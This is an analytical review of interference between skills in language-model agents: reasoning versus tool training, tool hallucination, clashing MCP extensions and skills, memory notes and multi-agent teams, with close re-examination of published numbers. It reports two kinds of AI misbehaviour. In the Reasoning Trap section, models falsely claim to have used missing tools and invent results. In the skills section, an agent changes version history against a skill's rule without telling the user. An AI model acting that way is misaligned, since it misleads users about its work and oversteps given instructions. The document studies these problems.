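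The loss is shared less evenly when one gradient is longer. In the agent tasks that *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) examined, only 4 per cent of the tokens a model wrote were actions, and the reasoning tokens dominated the update. If the squared length of each gradient were proportional to its number of tokens, a fixed-length step would give reasoning 98 per cent of its possible progress and tool use only 20 per cent. That could slow the learning of tool use considerably. Giving action tokens more weight would correct this without separate parameters for each skill, and *Resolving Action Bottleneck* proposes a method of this kind.

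This calculation covers only small steps. Over a long training run, the parameters may move into a region where progress on one skill does harm the other. Near-orthogonal gradients don't rule this out, but they aren't evidence for it either.

### DART

Li and colleagues' remedy, Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART), gives each type of token its own trainable parameters. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a layer with weights W and input x, the output becomes

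W x + B A x

where A and B are narrow matrices. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains only 64,000. DART has two such adapters. Markers in the text show where a search query begins and ends, and the software switches from the reasoning adapter to the tool adapter between them. An update from a search query can then never change the parameters that the model uses for reasoning.

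The baseline is joint training with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DART also uses. Each score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Joint training | DART | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 0.336 | 0.399 | +0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 0.303 | 0.405 | +0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.396 | 0.420 | +0.024 |
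| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 0.350 | 0.416 | +0.066 |

The average gain is about 6.4 percentage points. The joint scores come from *Search-R1* (2025), which introduced this way of training a model to search, though its table lists 0.312 for the 3B Base model instead of 0.303. Another result in that table weakens the case for separation. The 7B Base model trained jointly with PPO, an older algorithm, scored 0.431, higher than either of DART's 7B scores. Switching to PPO with fully shared parameters raised the score by 8.1 points, compared with 6.6 from separating the parameters.

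Extra capacity is unlikely to explain DART's advantage over joint training. A single rank-16 adapter, which has as many trainable parameters as DART's two rank-8 adapters, did about as well as ordinary joint training, and DART's own scores hardly changed with adapters of rank 8, 16 or 32. DART improved both tool use and reasoning. It found relevant documents more often than the jointly trained model, and it still answered better when both models had to use the documents that the jointly trained model had found.

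Li and colleagues trained two complete models, one for reasoning and one for searching, as an upper bound. DART performed nearly as well as this pair while using much less memory and without reprocessing the whole conversation at each handover. This suggests that DART provides most of the benefit of separating the two skills.

None of these checks shows why separation helps. Two adapters can each take a full-length step, so by the fixed-length arithmetic DART should have an advantage even without conflict. Li and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and a jointly trained adapter with more steps, a higher learning rate or more weight on search tokens might match it. But they describe the models in the coefficient analysis as trained to convergence, which would be evidence against slow learning as the explanation. Another useful control would keep two adapters but assign tokens to them by some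 other rule, such as position in the text. If that worked equally well, the split between reasoning and tool use would not be the cause.

The DART results don't support the coefficients either. Li and colleagues set DART's reasoning-tool coefficient to zero by definition, because its adapters share no trainable parameters. But they also report scores with only one adapter on, so the actual contrast can be estimated. The table uses the Instruct models for the scores with both adapters on.

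| Model and benchmark | Tool adapter | Reasoning adapter | Both | Base score for zero contrast | Tool hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, NQ | 0.372 | 0.448 | 0.451 | 0.369 | 0.248 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 0.283 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| 7B, NQ | 0.378 | 0.449 | 0.467 | 0.360 | 0.305 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 0.332 | 0.412 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.255 |

With the 3B model on NQ, the contrast is negative unless the base model scores at least 0.369 without either adapter. That is very unlikely, since the tool hybrid, which combines the base model's reasoning with a trained model's searches, scores only 0.248. The other three rows support the same conclusion, as do log-odds and DART's scores for the Base versions. The adapters were trained together, so switching one off isn't quite the same as never training it. Even so, two skills with separate parameters almost certainly show a negative contrast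 here and score best when both are active. This is redundancy, so a negative coefficient in the joint model is weak evidence that the skills compete for parameters.

### Wrong credit and separate teachers

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers another explanation for why reasoning and tool calling can both get worse during joint training. Wrong attempts can contain more tool-call text per turn than correct ones. Models also tend to call a tool again after an error, which lengthens the attempt with more calls. Since every token in a wrong attempt has a negative advantage, training can discourage tool calls in general.

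Suppose a correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and 20 tool-call tokens, while a wrong one has an advantage of −1 and 60. The average advantage per tool-call token is (20 − 60) / 80 = −0.5. The proposed fix adds the smallest constant that raises this average to zero, here 0.5, so tool-call tokens get an advantage of +1.5 in the correct attempt and −0.5 in the wrong one. Together with extra training on when to start a call, this raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.61 points for Qwen2.5-3B. The gains come from changing what the model learns from each token, without assigning reasoning and tool use to different parameters.

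Much larger models also show trade-offs between skills. *UI-MOPD* (2026) describes a "seesaw effect" in which each specialised stage of training tends to improve one skill at the expense of others. Mathematical training, for example, may shorten a model's reasoning and make its open-ended writing worse. The developers of MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 responded by training specialists separately and then using them to teach a single model. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten such teachers. Because the resulting model uses one set of parameters for all these skills, this practice suggests that large models have enough capacity for them and that much of the trouble comes from the order and method of training.

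### The Reasoning Trap

Training for reasoning can also weaken a model's ability to recognise that it lacks a suitable tool. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this with two sets of 296 requests, each of which requires a particular tool that the model doesn't have:

- No tool available: the user names a tool and asks the model to use it, but the model has no tools.
- Distractor tool: the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

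The correct response in both cases is to say that the necessary tool is missing. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it did not have, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. The rates include responses that invented a tool, called the irrelevant tool or answered the request directly.

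The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require tools. The table gives the failure rates in both conditions and the model's reward on separate tasks of the kind it trained on. The last two rows show attempts to repair the fully trained model.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool available | Distractor tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
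| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues added the direct-call version in their revised paper, published in July 2026. It used the same data and rewards but left out the written reasoning, and its failure rates rose much less. They take this as evidence that reasoning is responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But the direct-call version also learned less, reaching a reward of 0.28 compared with 0.45 for the reasoning version. A fairer comparison would use an earlier copy of the reasoning version, saved when its reward was also 0.28.

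The model's scores on two tests of instruction following fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a test of tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent, so a developer who relied on these three tests would have approved the training.

Yin and colleagues also trained the same model on GSM8K without tools. As its arithmetic improved over about 400 training steps, its failure rates rose in both conditions, so the model had not merely learned a habit of calling tools. But this doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the increase. GSM8K problems all have an answer, and the artificial tasks all come with the tools they need, so neither kind of training rewards a model for saying that it can't do something. Adding impossible tasks to the same training would test whether the lack of this reward explains the increase.

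In the maths result, training on reasoning raises the failure rates without any tool training, so this is also not a joint loss. It resembles the case of the outdated notes discussed earlier. A developer could detect the damage by running the missing-tool test after any reasoning training.

Yin and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its internal activity before and after the maths training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for the missing-tool requests. This may only reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. When the researchers trained a model on tool tasks, its activity changed by similar amounts for tool tasks and maths problems.

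Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. With no tool available, DeepSeek-V3 failed on 10.8 per cent of requests, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed on 17.6 per cent. For Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, the failure rate rose from 1.0 per cent (3 requests) in the standard version to 4.4 per cent (13 requests) in the reasoning version. With a distractor tool, its rate rose from 15.5 to 21.3 per cent. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its failure rate with a distractor tool from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent. Its parameters stayed the same, so that increase arose at run time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the low rates for Kimi-K2 suggest that the near-total failure of the small trained model is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

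### The cost of the fixes

The warning in the prompt, which told the model not to use any tools it had not explicitly received, barely helped. The second fix was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. When the tool was missing, the better response said so and the worse one gave a made-up result. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, the training also included pairs in which the tool was available, where the better response used it and the worse one was a refusal.

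This removed about 62 per cent of the increase in failures without a tool and 63 per cent of the increase with a distractor. It also removed 0.11 of the 0.23 gain in reward, or nearly half. Compared with the original, the repaired model was still better at tool tasks but also still more likely to invent results.

Two fixes applied to one small model are not enough evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that this trade-off is unavoidable. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* reports that its method, Relign, led to fewer invented or misused tools and more reliable task performance. Relign gives the model additional actions, including asking the user for clarification, switching to another tool and putting off the call.

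## Many tools, memories and instructions in one context window

Users who add extensions to a finished agent have much less control than the developers who train a model, who choose its training data and can correct what goes wrong. An extension is anything added to an agent from outside, such as an MCP server (a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol), a skill, or a file of instructions in a project. Developers usually test each extension separately from others.

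Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions*, a June 2026 article for developers, describes how a developer can measure an extension and find that it helps, only for the agent's work to get worse when a user installs it alongside 14 others. The user then blames the model. Microsoft reports that it has measured such reversals with as few as one other extension present, but it publishes no scores. Its only figures are an illustration of a joint loss, in which one extension adds 15 per cent, another adds 12 and the two together add 10.

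### Similar names and overlapping jobs

In September 2025, Microsoft Research published a survey of 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries. It found 775 tools that shared a name with another server's tool, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". Identical names are easier to deal with than similar ones. Easterbrook and Payne explain that model providers reject a request that contains two tools with the same name, so some harnesses add the server's name to each tool's name. Similar names cause no error. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to "set up auth for my app". One tool can "manage authentication settings" and another can "configure identity and access". The model has to select one, but the request doesn't make clear which one the user wants.

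When a model has to guess between similar tools, small details can affect which one it chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 169 tools named "send_email" in a collection of 367,174 tools, with 78 different sets of input fields. They then had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between two email tools that differed only in the name of one field. In the first tool, the field was named "to". When the field in the second tool was named "receiver", the models chose the second tool in 35 to 51 per cent of cases. When it was named "recipient_id", they chose the second tool in only 1 to 10 per cent of cases, perhaps because the name suggests an account number.

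Such preferences are harmless if the tools are interchangeable. All five models also chose the right tool when a request included a copy to a second person and only one tool could send it. The preferences are dangerous when tools seem to do the same job but do it differently.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, measured this danger with skills, which an agent opens when their short descriptions match the task. They estimate from 20,947 public code repositories that nearly one in four installed skills does the same job as another skill installed alongside it. In one of their tests, a project's skill for saving a handoff note included an instruction not to change the project's version history. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the note without changing the history when this was the only skill available. When a similar skill was added, the model followed that one instead, recorded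 the work in the history and didn't tell the user which skill it had used.

Yan and colleagues tested 312 pairs of skills with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Adding a similar skill lowered the share of runs that used the installed one by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill lowered it by 5.9. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so a benchmark that counts completed tasks would not show the change. But the share of the installed skill's main requirements that they met fell by 2.6 points, and the share of requirements that only this skill imposed fell by 5.6 points. The loss is modest partly because the agents left the installed skill unused in 30.3 per cent of runs even without a competing skill.

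The researchers also wrote a guard that blocks the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill and points it to the installed one. The agent switched in 96 per cent of these cases. In a new experiment on the pairs most at risk, agents met more of the installed skill's own requirements with the guard than without it, an increase of 9.1 percentage points. But the guard works only if someone has decided in advance which skill the agent should use.

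### Long descriptions and oversized outputs

Most servers in the Microsoft Research survey offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256 and the next ten more than 100 each. OpenAI suggests using fewer than 20 tools at a time. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) collects public audits that put the descriptions of GitHub's 93 tools at about 55,000 tokens. That is more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window, but only 5.5 per cent of a million-token one.

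A harness may cut descriptions long before the window is full. Claude Code limits its list of skills to 1 per cent of the window. Yan and colleagues raised this limit for their experiment because it would have removed at least one of the two competing descriptions from 95.8 per cent of the lists shown to Opus 5. In ordinary use, adding one skill could therefore hide another's description.

Models also choose less well from longer lists. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three older models picked the right tool about 10 percentage points less often from 100 tools than from 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 88.2 per cent. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the loss came between one and ten installed skills, with little further change up to 30. The models mostly failed by using no skill, and less often by using the wrong one.

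Extra tools don't always do measurable harm. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) removed two unneeded tool servers from agents running GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no significant change in accuracy, but with 25 runs per version, only a large effect would have been detectable. The experiments with a single unneeded tool showed that the effect varies greatly between models.

A tool's output can take far more space than its description. Microsoft Research obtained successful responses from 1,312 tools. Half returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but 16 returned more than 128,000, the entire context window of GPT-4o. The largest average was 557,766 tokens, so a second call to that tool would overflow even a million-token window. The harness then has to shorten or discard something, which may be another extension's instructions or results. The harness can prevent this by splitting long outputs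 into pages or summarising them before the model reads them.

The survey counts features that could cause interference but didn't test whether agents failed because of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the test calls, so the response lengths may differ in ordinary use. Many popular servers require a login, which limited the tests.

### Contradictory instructions

An extension's instructions may specify version 3 of a software library while the team's project file specifies version 2 because of older systems. The model reads both, and according to Microsoft, the result depends on the order and wording of the instructions and can change from run to run.

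*One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) tested such conflicts with 16 pairs of skills. Each skill had six rules and a worked example. In one pair, both skills explain how to write the note that accompanies a change to a program. One requires the note to begin with a word such as "feat" or "fix" and the other requires it to begin with a ticket number, so no note can follow both rules. Most of the remaining rules are compatible. For example, one skill requires a line about risk and the other requires a line naming the affected component.

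Both skill files were in the context window, so the models didn't have to choose which to open. Seven models followed 93 to 99 per cent of a skill's rules when that skill was alone, but only 61 to 62 per cent when another skill for the same job was present. Adding an unrelated skill made no difference, which rules out length as the cause.

The contradiction explains little of the drop. Even with it, the best possible answer would follow 11 of the 12 rules, or 92 per cent. An answer that followed one skill completely and the other only where the two agree would follow seven, or 58 per cent. The models came much closer to the lower figure. In 45 to 78 per cent of outputs, depending on the model, they followed every rule unique to one skill and none unique to the other.

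The worked examples caused most of this, because each showed an answer that followed a single skill. When both files instead ended with the same example of an answer that followed both skills, one skill overrode the other in only 1 to 15 per cent of outputs. Telling the models which skill had priority didn't restore the dropped rules. The most effective fix was a single merged file written by Claude Opus 5.5. With it, all seven models followed 96 to 99 per cent of the compatible rules.

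The strongest models in this test were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, and the researchers wrote the skills to conflict. The evidence on a newer model, Opus 5, is mixed. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, Opus 5 often read both skills, and opening the similar skill first did not lower the share of the installed skill's own requirements that it met. But in the runs where Opus 5 chose the similar skill first, the guard raised this share by 12.8 points.

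### Help written for another model

An MCP server sends the same tool descriptions to every model, although models respond differently to them. OpenAI advises developers to include examples in tool descriptions but warns that examples may hurt reasoning models. A description that suits one user's agent may therefore work poorly for another's.

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a related mismatch when one model writes tools for another. GPT-5-mini wrote short programs for common operations on websites, such as searching a shop. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, these tools raised GPT-5-nano's success rate from 24.4 to 28.6 per cent but lowered the stronger GPT-5's from 52.9 to 50.9 per cent. GPT-5's loss is about 15 tasks out of more than 750 and could be due to chance.

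On one of the sites, a discussion forum, the researchers varied which model wrote the tools. GPT-5 scored 47.4 per cent without tools, 37.7 with tools written by GPT-4o, 39.5 with tools written by GPT-5-mini and 48.2 with tools it wrote itself. This suggests that tools written by a weaker model can make a stronger one perform worse. But the forum has only a little over 100 tasks, and the researchers picked it because its results showed a clear trend. Human-written tools helped all five models, so strong models can still benefit from good tools.

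### Stored facts and stored reflections

Two accurate memories can also give conflicting guidance. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (May 2026), Li and Tao studied an agent that answers questions by querying a database. The agent, running Claude 3.5 Haiku, had five attempts at each question. It succeeded if any attempt gave the right answer, but it got no feedback during the test on whether an attempt was correct.

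After an attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write notes for later attempts. Some notes were facts about the database, and others were reflections, in which the model diagnosed a poor attempt and proposed a new plan. One question asked for the notes on a match that ended by decision. The stored facts included the name of the right table, "Tournament Results", and its relevant columns, so the agent no longer needed to list the tables. But the plan in the stored reflection still began with listing all of them.

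With only the facts in memory, the agent skipped listing the tables in all four later attempts and finished in three or four steps. With both the facts and the plan in memory, it listed the tables in three of the four later attempts and needed five to seven steps. It followed the plan even though the facts had made the plan's first step unnecessary.

Li and Tao tested this on 51 questions from the WikiSQL benchmark and 49 from the WikiTQ benchmark. The last two columns of the table are for WikiSQL.

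| Memory | WikiSQL solved | WikiTQ solved | Later attempts that skipped listing tables | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 (49.0%) | 20 (40.8%) | 4% | 6.1 |
| Facts | 24 (47.1%) | 17 (34.7%) | 77% | 4.9 |
| Reflections | 30 (58.8%) | 24 (49.0%) | 5% | 6.4 |
| Both | 27 (52.9%) | 23 (46.9%) | 20% | 5.9 |

Adding facts to reflections lowered success on WikiSQL from 58.8 to 52.9 per cent, a difference of only three questions. Because both versions answered the same questions, a test of the difference counts only those that one version solved and the other missed. The strongest evidence of harm would be if the combined memory lost three questions and gained none. Even then, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, so the p-value cannot be below 0.25. The sample doesn't support the claim that combining the memories lowers accuracy.

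The scores also don't meet the definition of joint loss, because facts alone didn't raise accuracy on either benchmark. The interaction contrast is −2 questions on WikiSQL and +2 on WikiTQ, which is consistent with noise. Even the benefit of reflections is uncertain, since on WikiSQL they gained five questions and lost two (p = 0.45).

The evidence on efficiency is much stronger. Adding reflections reduced the share of later attempts that skipped the unnecessary step from 77 to 20 per cent on WikiSQL and from 70 to 23 per cent on WikiTQ. Facts alone saved 1.2 steps per attempt on WikiSQL but only 0.5 when the agent also had reflections, so the reflections cancelled much of the facts' benefit. A harness might avoid this by showing the stored facts to the model that writes the reflections, so it can leave out steps the agent no longer needs.

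### The same change in different harnesses

Whether an extension helps also depends on the harness. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, removing the tools mostly helped OpenCode and mostly hurt ZeroClaw. Both harnesses had tools for running commands, handling files and reading the web, but ZeroClaw also had tools for scheduling and weather, which are of little use for mathematics and science questions. The number of irrelevant tools is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing them. However, ZeroClaw also had a calculator, and removing everything at once doesn't show which tool mattered.

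Memory had similarly inconsistent effects. Zhou and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B build up a memory on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, froze the memory, and tested the model on the 2026 problems. The memory raised the model's score in OpenCode but lowered it in ZeroClaw and a third harness, OpenClaw. OpenCode inserts earlier solutions into the prompt, while the other two search for stored summaries, but the harnesses differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the results. With memory, Qwen still scored lower in all three harnesses than the 89.2 per cent it achieved without one.

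Adding a library of skills raised accuracy in only 2 of 16 comparisons, even though the agents used the libraries. For example, Kimi-K2.6 with ZeroClaw opened the mathematics library in every attempt at the GPQA science questions, and its accuracy still fell.

### Loading only the relevant tools

Like Claude Code, several other harnesses now load full tool descriptions only when the model needs them, and some give the model a search tool to find them. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Codex does this for MCP tools by default. Hermes, another agent, switches to this method when descriptions of external tools would fill more than 10 per cent of the window.

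In a simulation with 120 tools, Sadani and Kumar cut the tool descriptions sent on each turn from 47,300 tokens to 2,400. The lower figure seems to leave out the short summaries that stay in the context window, which they put at about 4,800 tokens. Including these would still give a reduction of about 85 per cent. Their figures for task success are projections, since they ran no live agents.

RAG-MCP, a system that Gan and Sun presented in 2025, shows the model only the most relevant tools. According to tianpan.co's *The Over-Tooled Agent Problem* (2026), this raised the rate of correct tool choices from 13.62 to 43 per cent, which still left more than half of the choices wrong.

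Loading tools on demand fails if the search misses a tool that the task requires. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) placed 511 tools behind a simple keyword search. The three strongest models found 87 to 88 per cent of the tools in the reference solutions and called 81 to 83 per cent. If a task needs three tools and the model has an independent 87.5 per cent chance of finding each, it will find all three only 67 per cent of the time. Some tasks may have other solutions, so missing a tool from the reference solution doesn't always mean failure.

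The model may also not search at all. In one experiment in *SkillBrowser* (2026), GLM-5.1 found the right skill every time it searched, but it searched in only 34 per cent of runs. A better search tool would not help in the other 66 per cent. A harness could search automatically for each request, but this might load tools that a simple question doesn't need.

Filtering by relevance also does little to stop interference between extensions that do the same job, because the same request matches both. Yan and colleagues found that similar skills displaced one another in Claude Code, even though it loaded skills on demand. The agent chose between them by their names and short descriptions, before reading either skill's rules. To fix this, the user has to remove one skill, give one priority with a guard, or merge the two into a single file.

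## Adding more agents to systems that use tools

A developer can split work among several agents, each with its own context window, so that tools and instructions don't crowd one another in a single window. An agent that reads company accounts then doesn't have the tools for booking meetings in its window. But using several agents has drawbacks that using one doesn't, and on some tasks they outweigh the benefit.

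Suppose a system is allowed 12 steps on a task that takes six steps in a fixed order. A single agent could finish it. If three agents split the 12 steps equally, each gets four and uses some of them to send messages, so none can finish the task alone.

Agents also lose information when they communicate through messages. A subagent leaves most of what it reads out of the summary it sends to the agent that assigned the task. This filtering is usually the reason to use a subagent, but it does harm if the summary omits a detail that the assigning agent needs.

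Errors can spread between agents too. If one agent misreads revenue of 40 million as 400 million, another agent that uses that figure to calculate growth will get the wrong result unless someone first checks the figure against the source.

### Financial analysis and sequential planning

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

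- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: a coordinating agent divides the task among three others and checks their results.
- Decentralised: three agents debate over three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

The experiments covered nine models, from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used six benchmarks and included 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change for three of the teams.

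| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 5 | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 7 | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
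| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The centralised team answered 63.1 per cent of financial questions correctly, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. These questions divide naturally into parts that agents can research separately. One agent studied news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on its operations. A single agent had to research these topics one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

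Crafting an object in PlanCraft doesn't divide this way. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move six pieces of diorite into a grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is immediate and every agent can see the inventory.

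The independent agents lost 70 per cent on PlanCraft, more than a sensible team would, because they never compared their answers. But even the hybrid team, the best of the four on this benchmark, lost 39.1 per cent.

Kim and colleagues aimed to give every system the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their other figures don't fit this. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the decentralised team could take 27. The single agent's success per 1,000 tokens was also five times the hybrid team's, although their overall success rates were almost equal (46.6 and 45.2 per cent). These figures can't all be right if both systems used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more tokens than the single agent, their losses are more striking and their gains less impressive.

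Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of the extra work that failed coordination caused, but VentureBeat repeated them as a multiplication of errors. The single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks, so a team couldn't fail 17 times as often. Teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent.

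A coordinator's checks seem to help. Centralised teams overlooked information they already had in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent teams. But more communication also led to misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 12.4 per cent of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8 per cent in centralised ones.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents stop paying off once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The reasoning is plausible, because a better agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct while the cost of coordination remains. The number comes from a regression that predicts success rates, in which these two terms contain the number of agents n:

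0.040 × log(1 + n) − 0.236 × P × log(1 + n)

P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The terms cancel when P is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45 per cent. This point is very uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, so the 260 results carry less information than 260 independent ones would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's score alone remained significant. But that term shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better. It doesn't show whether teams help. A term that combines the single agent's score with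 error amplification also remained significant (p = 0.030) and gives the threshold some indirect support.

The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94 per cent) from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce this figure if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. This comparison makes it easy for teams to win below the threshold, because if the single agent and the four teams were all equally good, one of the teams would come first four times out of five. If the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right in 13 of the 16 cases.

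Each of these scores also comes from only 20 tasks. A lucky run by the single agent can both lift a case above the threshold and make the teams look worse by comparison, so chance alone produces some agreement with the rule.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, in the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. That description fits their tests of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, where the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34 to 48. The model with the best single-agent score gained least, as the rule would suggest. But the regression predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three models, and it did not do best with any of them.

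### Do tools and teams interfere?

Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* describes a "tool-coordination trade-off", in which the overhead of coordinating agents grows disproportionately as a task requires more tools. This would be interference between two common features, but the evidence for it is weak and may even support the opposite conclusion.

The claim relies on a regression coefficient of −0.096 for the product of efficiency and the number of tools. Efficiency is a system's success rate divided by the ratio of its turns to the single agent's turns. The single agent succeeds in 46.6 per cent of cases, so its efficiency is 0.466. The centralised team has almost the same success rate but takes 27.7 turns instead of 7.2, so its efficiency is 0.463 / 3.85 = 0.120. All the teams are less efficient than the single agent.

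Efficiency also has a coefficient of its own, −0.011. For a model of average capability and a task whose tool count is one standard deviation above average, an extra standard deviation of efficiency therefore changes predicted success by

−0.011 − 0.096 = −0.107

or a loss of about 11 percentage points. When the tool count is one standard deviation below average, the change is a gain of 8.5 points. Efficiency thus becomes less valuable as tools increase. Since the single agent is the most efficient system, this term favours teams on tasks with many tools, which is the opposite of the claimed trade-off.

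A different term, the number of extra turns multiplied by the number of tools, has the sign that would support the claim. Its coefficient was −0.162 and highly significant on four of the benchmarks, but with all six it shrank to −0.033 and was no longer significant (p = 0.211). The −0.096 coefficient isn't reliable either, since its p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 after allowing for similarity between results from the same benchmark.

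The raw scores also show little sign of the trade-off. On Workbench, which has 16 tools, the centralised and hybrid teams each did 1.2 per cent worse than a single agent, and the decentralised team did 5.6 per cent better. The worst losses were on PlanCraft, which has only four tools. Kim and colleagues write that the hybrid team's success rate fell to 21 per cent on Workbench, but a loss of 1.2 per cent would leave it at about 62 per cent. Their own worked example recommends a decentralised team for a task with 16 tools. The trade-off doesn't appear in the abstract of the journal version.

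Each benchmark has a fixed number of tools, so any other difference between the six benchmarks could explain an apparent effect of tool count. A proper test would run the same tasks in all four combinations of few or many tools with one agent or a team.

### A journal and a message board

In *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools*, Reed, Sugimura and Zangari (2025) scored Claude Code in four setups: with a journal, with a message board, with both and with neither. The agent worked through 34 Python programming problems three times in each setup. It could search the journal by meaning but could filter the board only by tags. Using either tool was optional.

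The experiment tests the tools of teamwork more than teamwork itself. The agent's "teammates" were other runs of the same model, and its journal was not fully private because the entries also went into a shared database. The records were empty at the start of the first pass. The second pass repeated the same 34 problems with those records available, so the agent could sometimes look up a solution, as one did when it found the answer to a logic puzzle in an earlier post.

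The table gives the average cost per problem in dollars. The hard problems are those on which the agent without either tool spent much more than average. There were six for Sonnet 3.7 and four for Sonnet 4.

| Problems, model and pass | Neither | Journal | Board | Both | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, Sonnet 3.7, first | 0.270 | 0.265 | 0.264 | 0.411 | Yes |
| All, Sonnet 3.7, second | 0.270 | 0.249 | 0.279 | 0.310 | No |
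| All, Sonnet 4, first | 0.267 | 0.257 | 0.329 | 0.340 | No |
| All, Sonnet 4, second | 0.267 | 0.243 | 0.301 | 0.345 | No |
| Hard, Sonnet 3.7, first | 0.720 | 0.608 | 0.436 | 0.562 | Yes |
| Hard, Sonnet 3.7, second | 0.720 | 0.520 | 0.565 | 0.611 | Yes |
| Hard, Sonnet 4, first | 0.805 | 0.556 | 0.868 | 0.806 | No |
| Hard, Sonnet 4, second | 0.805 | 0.483 | 0.736 | 0.847 | Yes |

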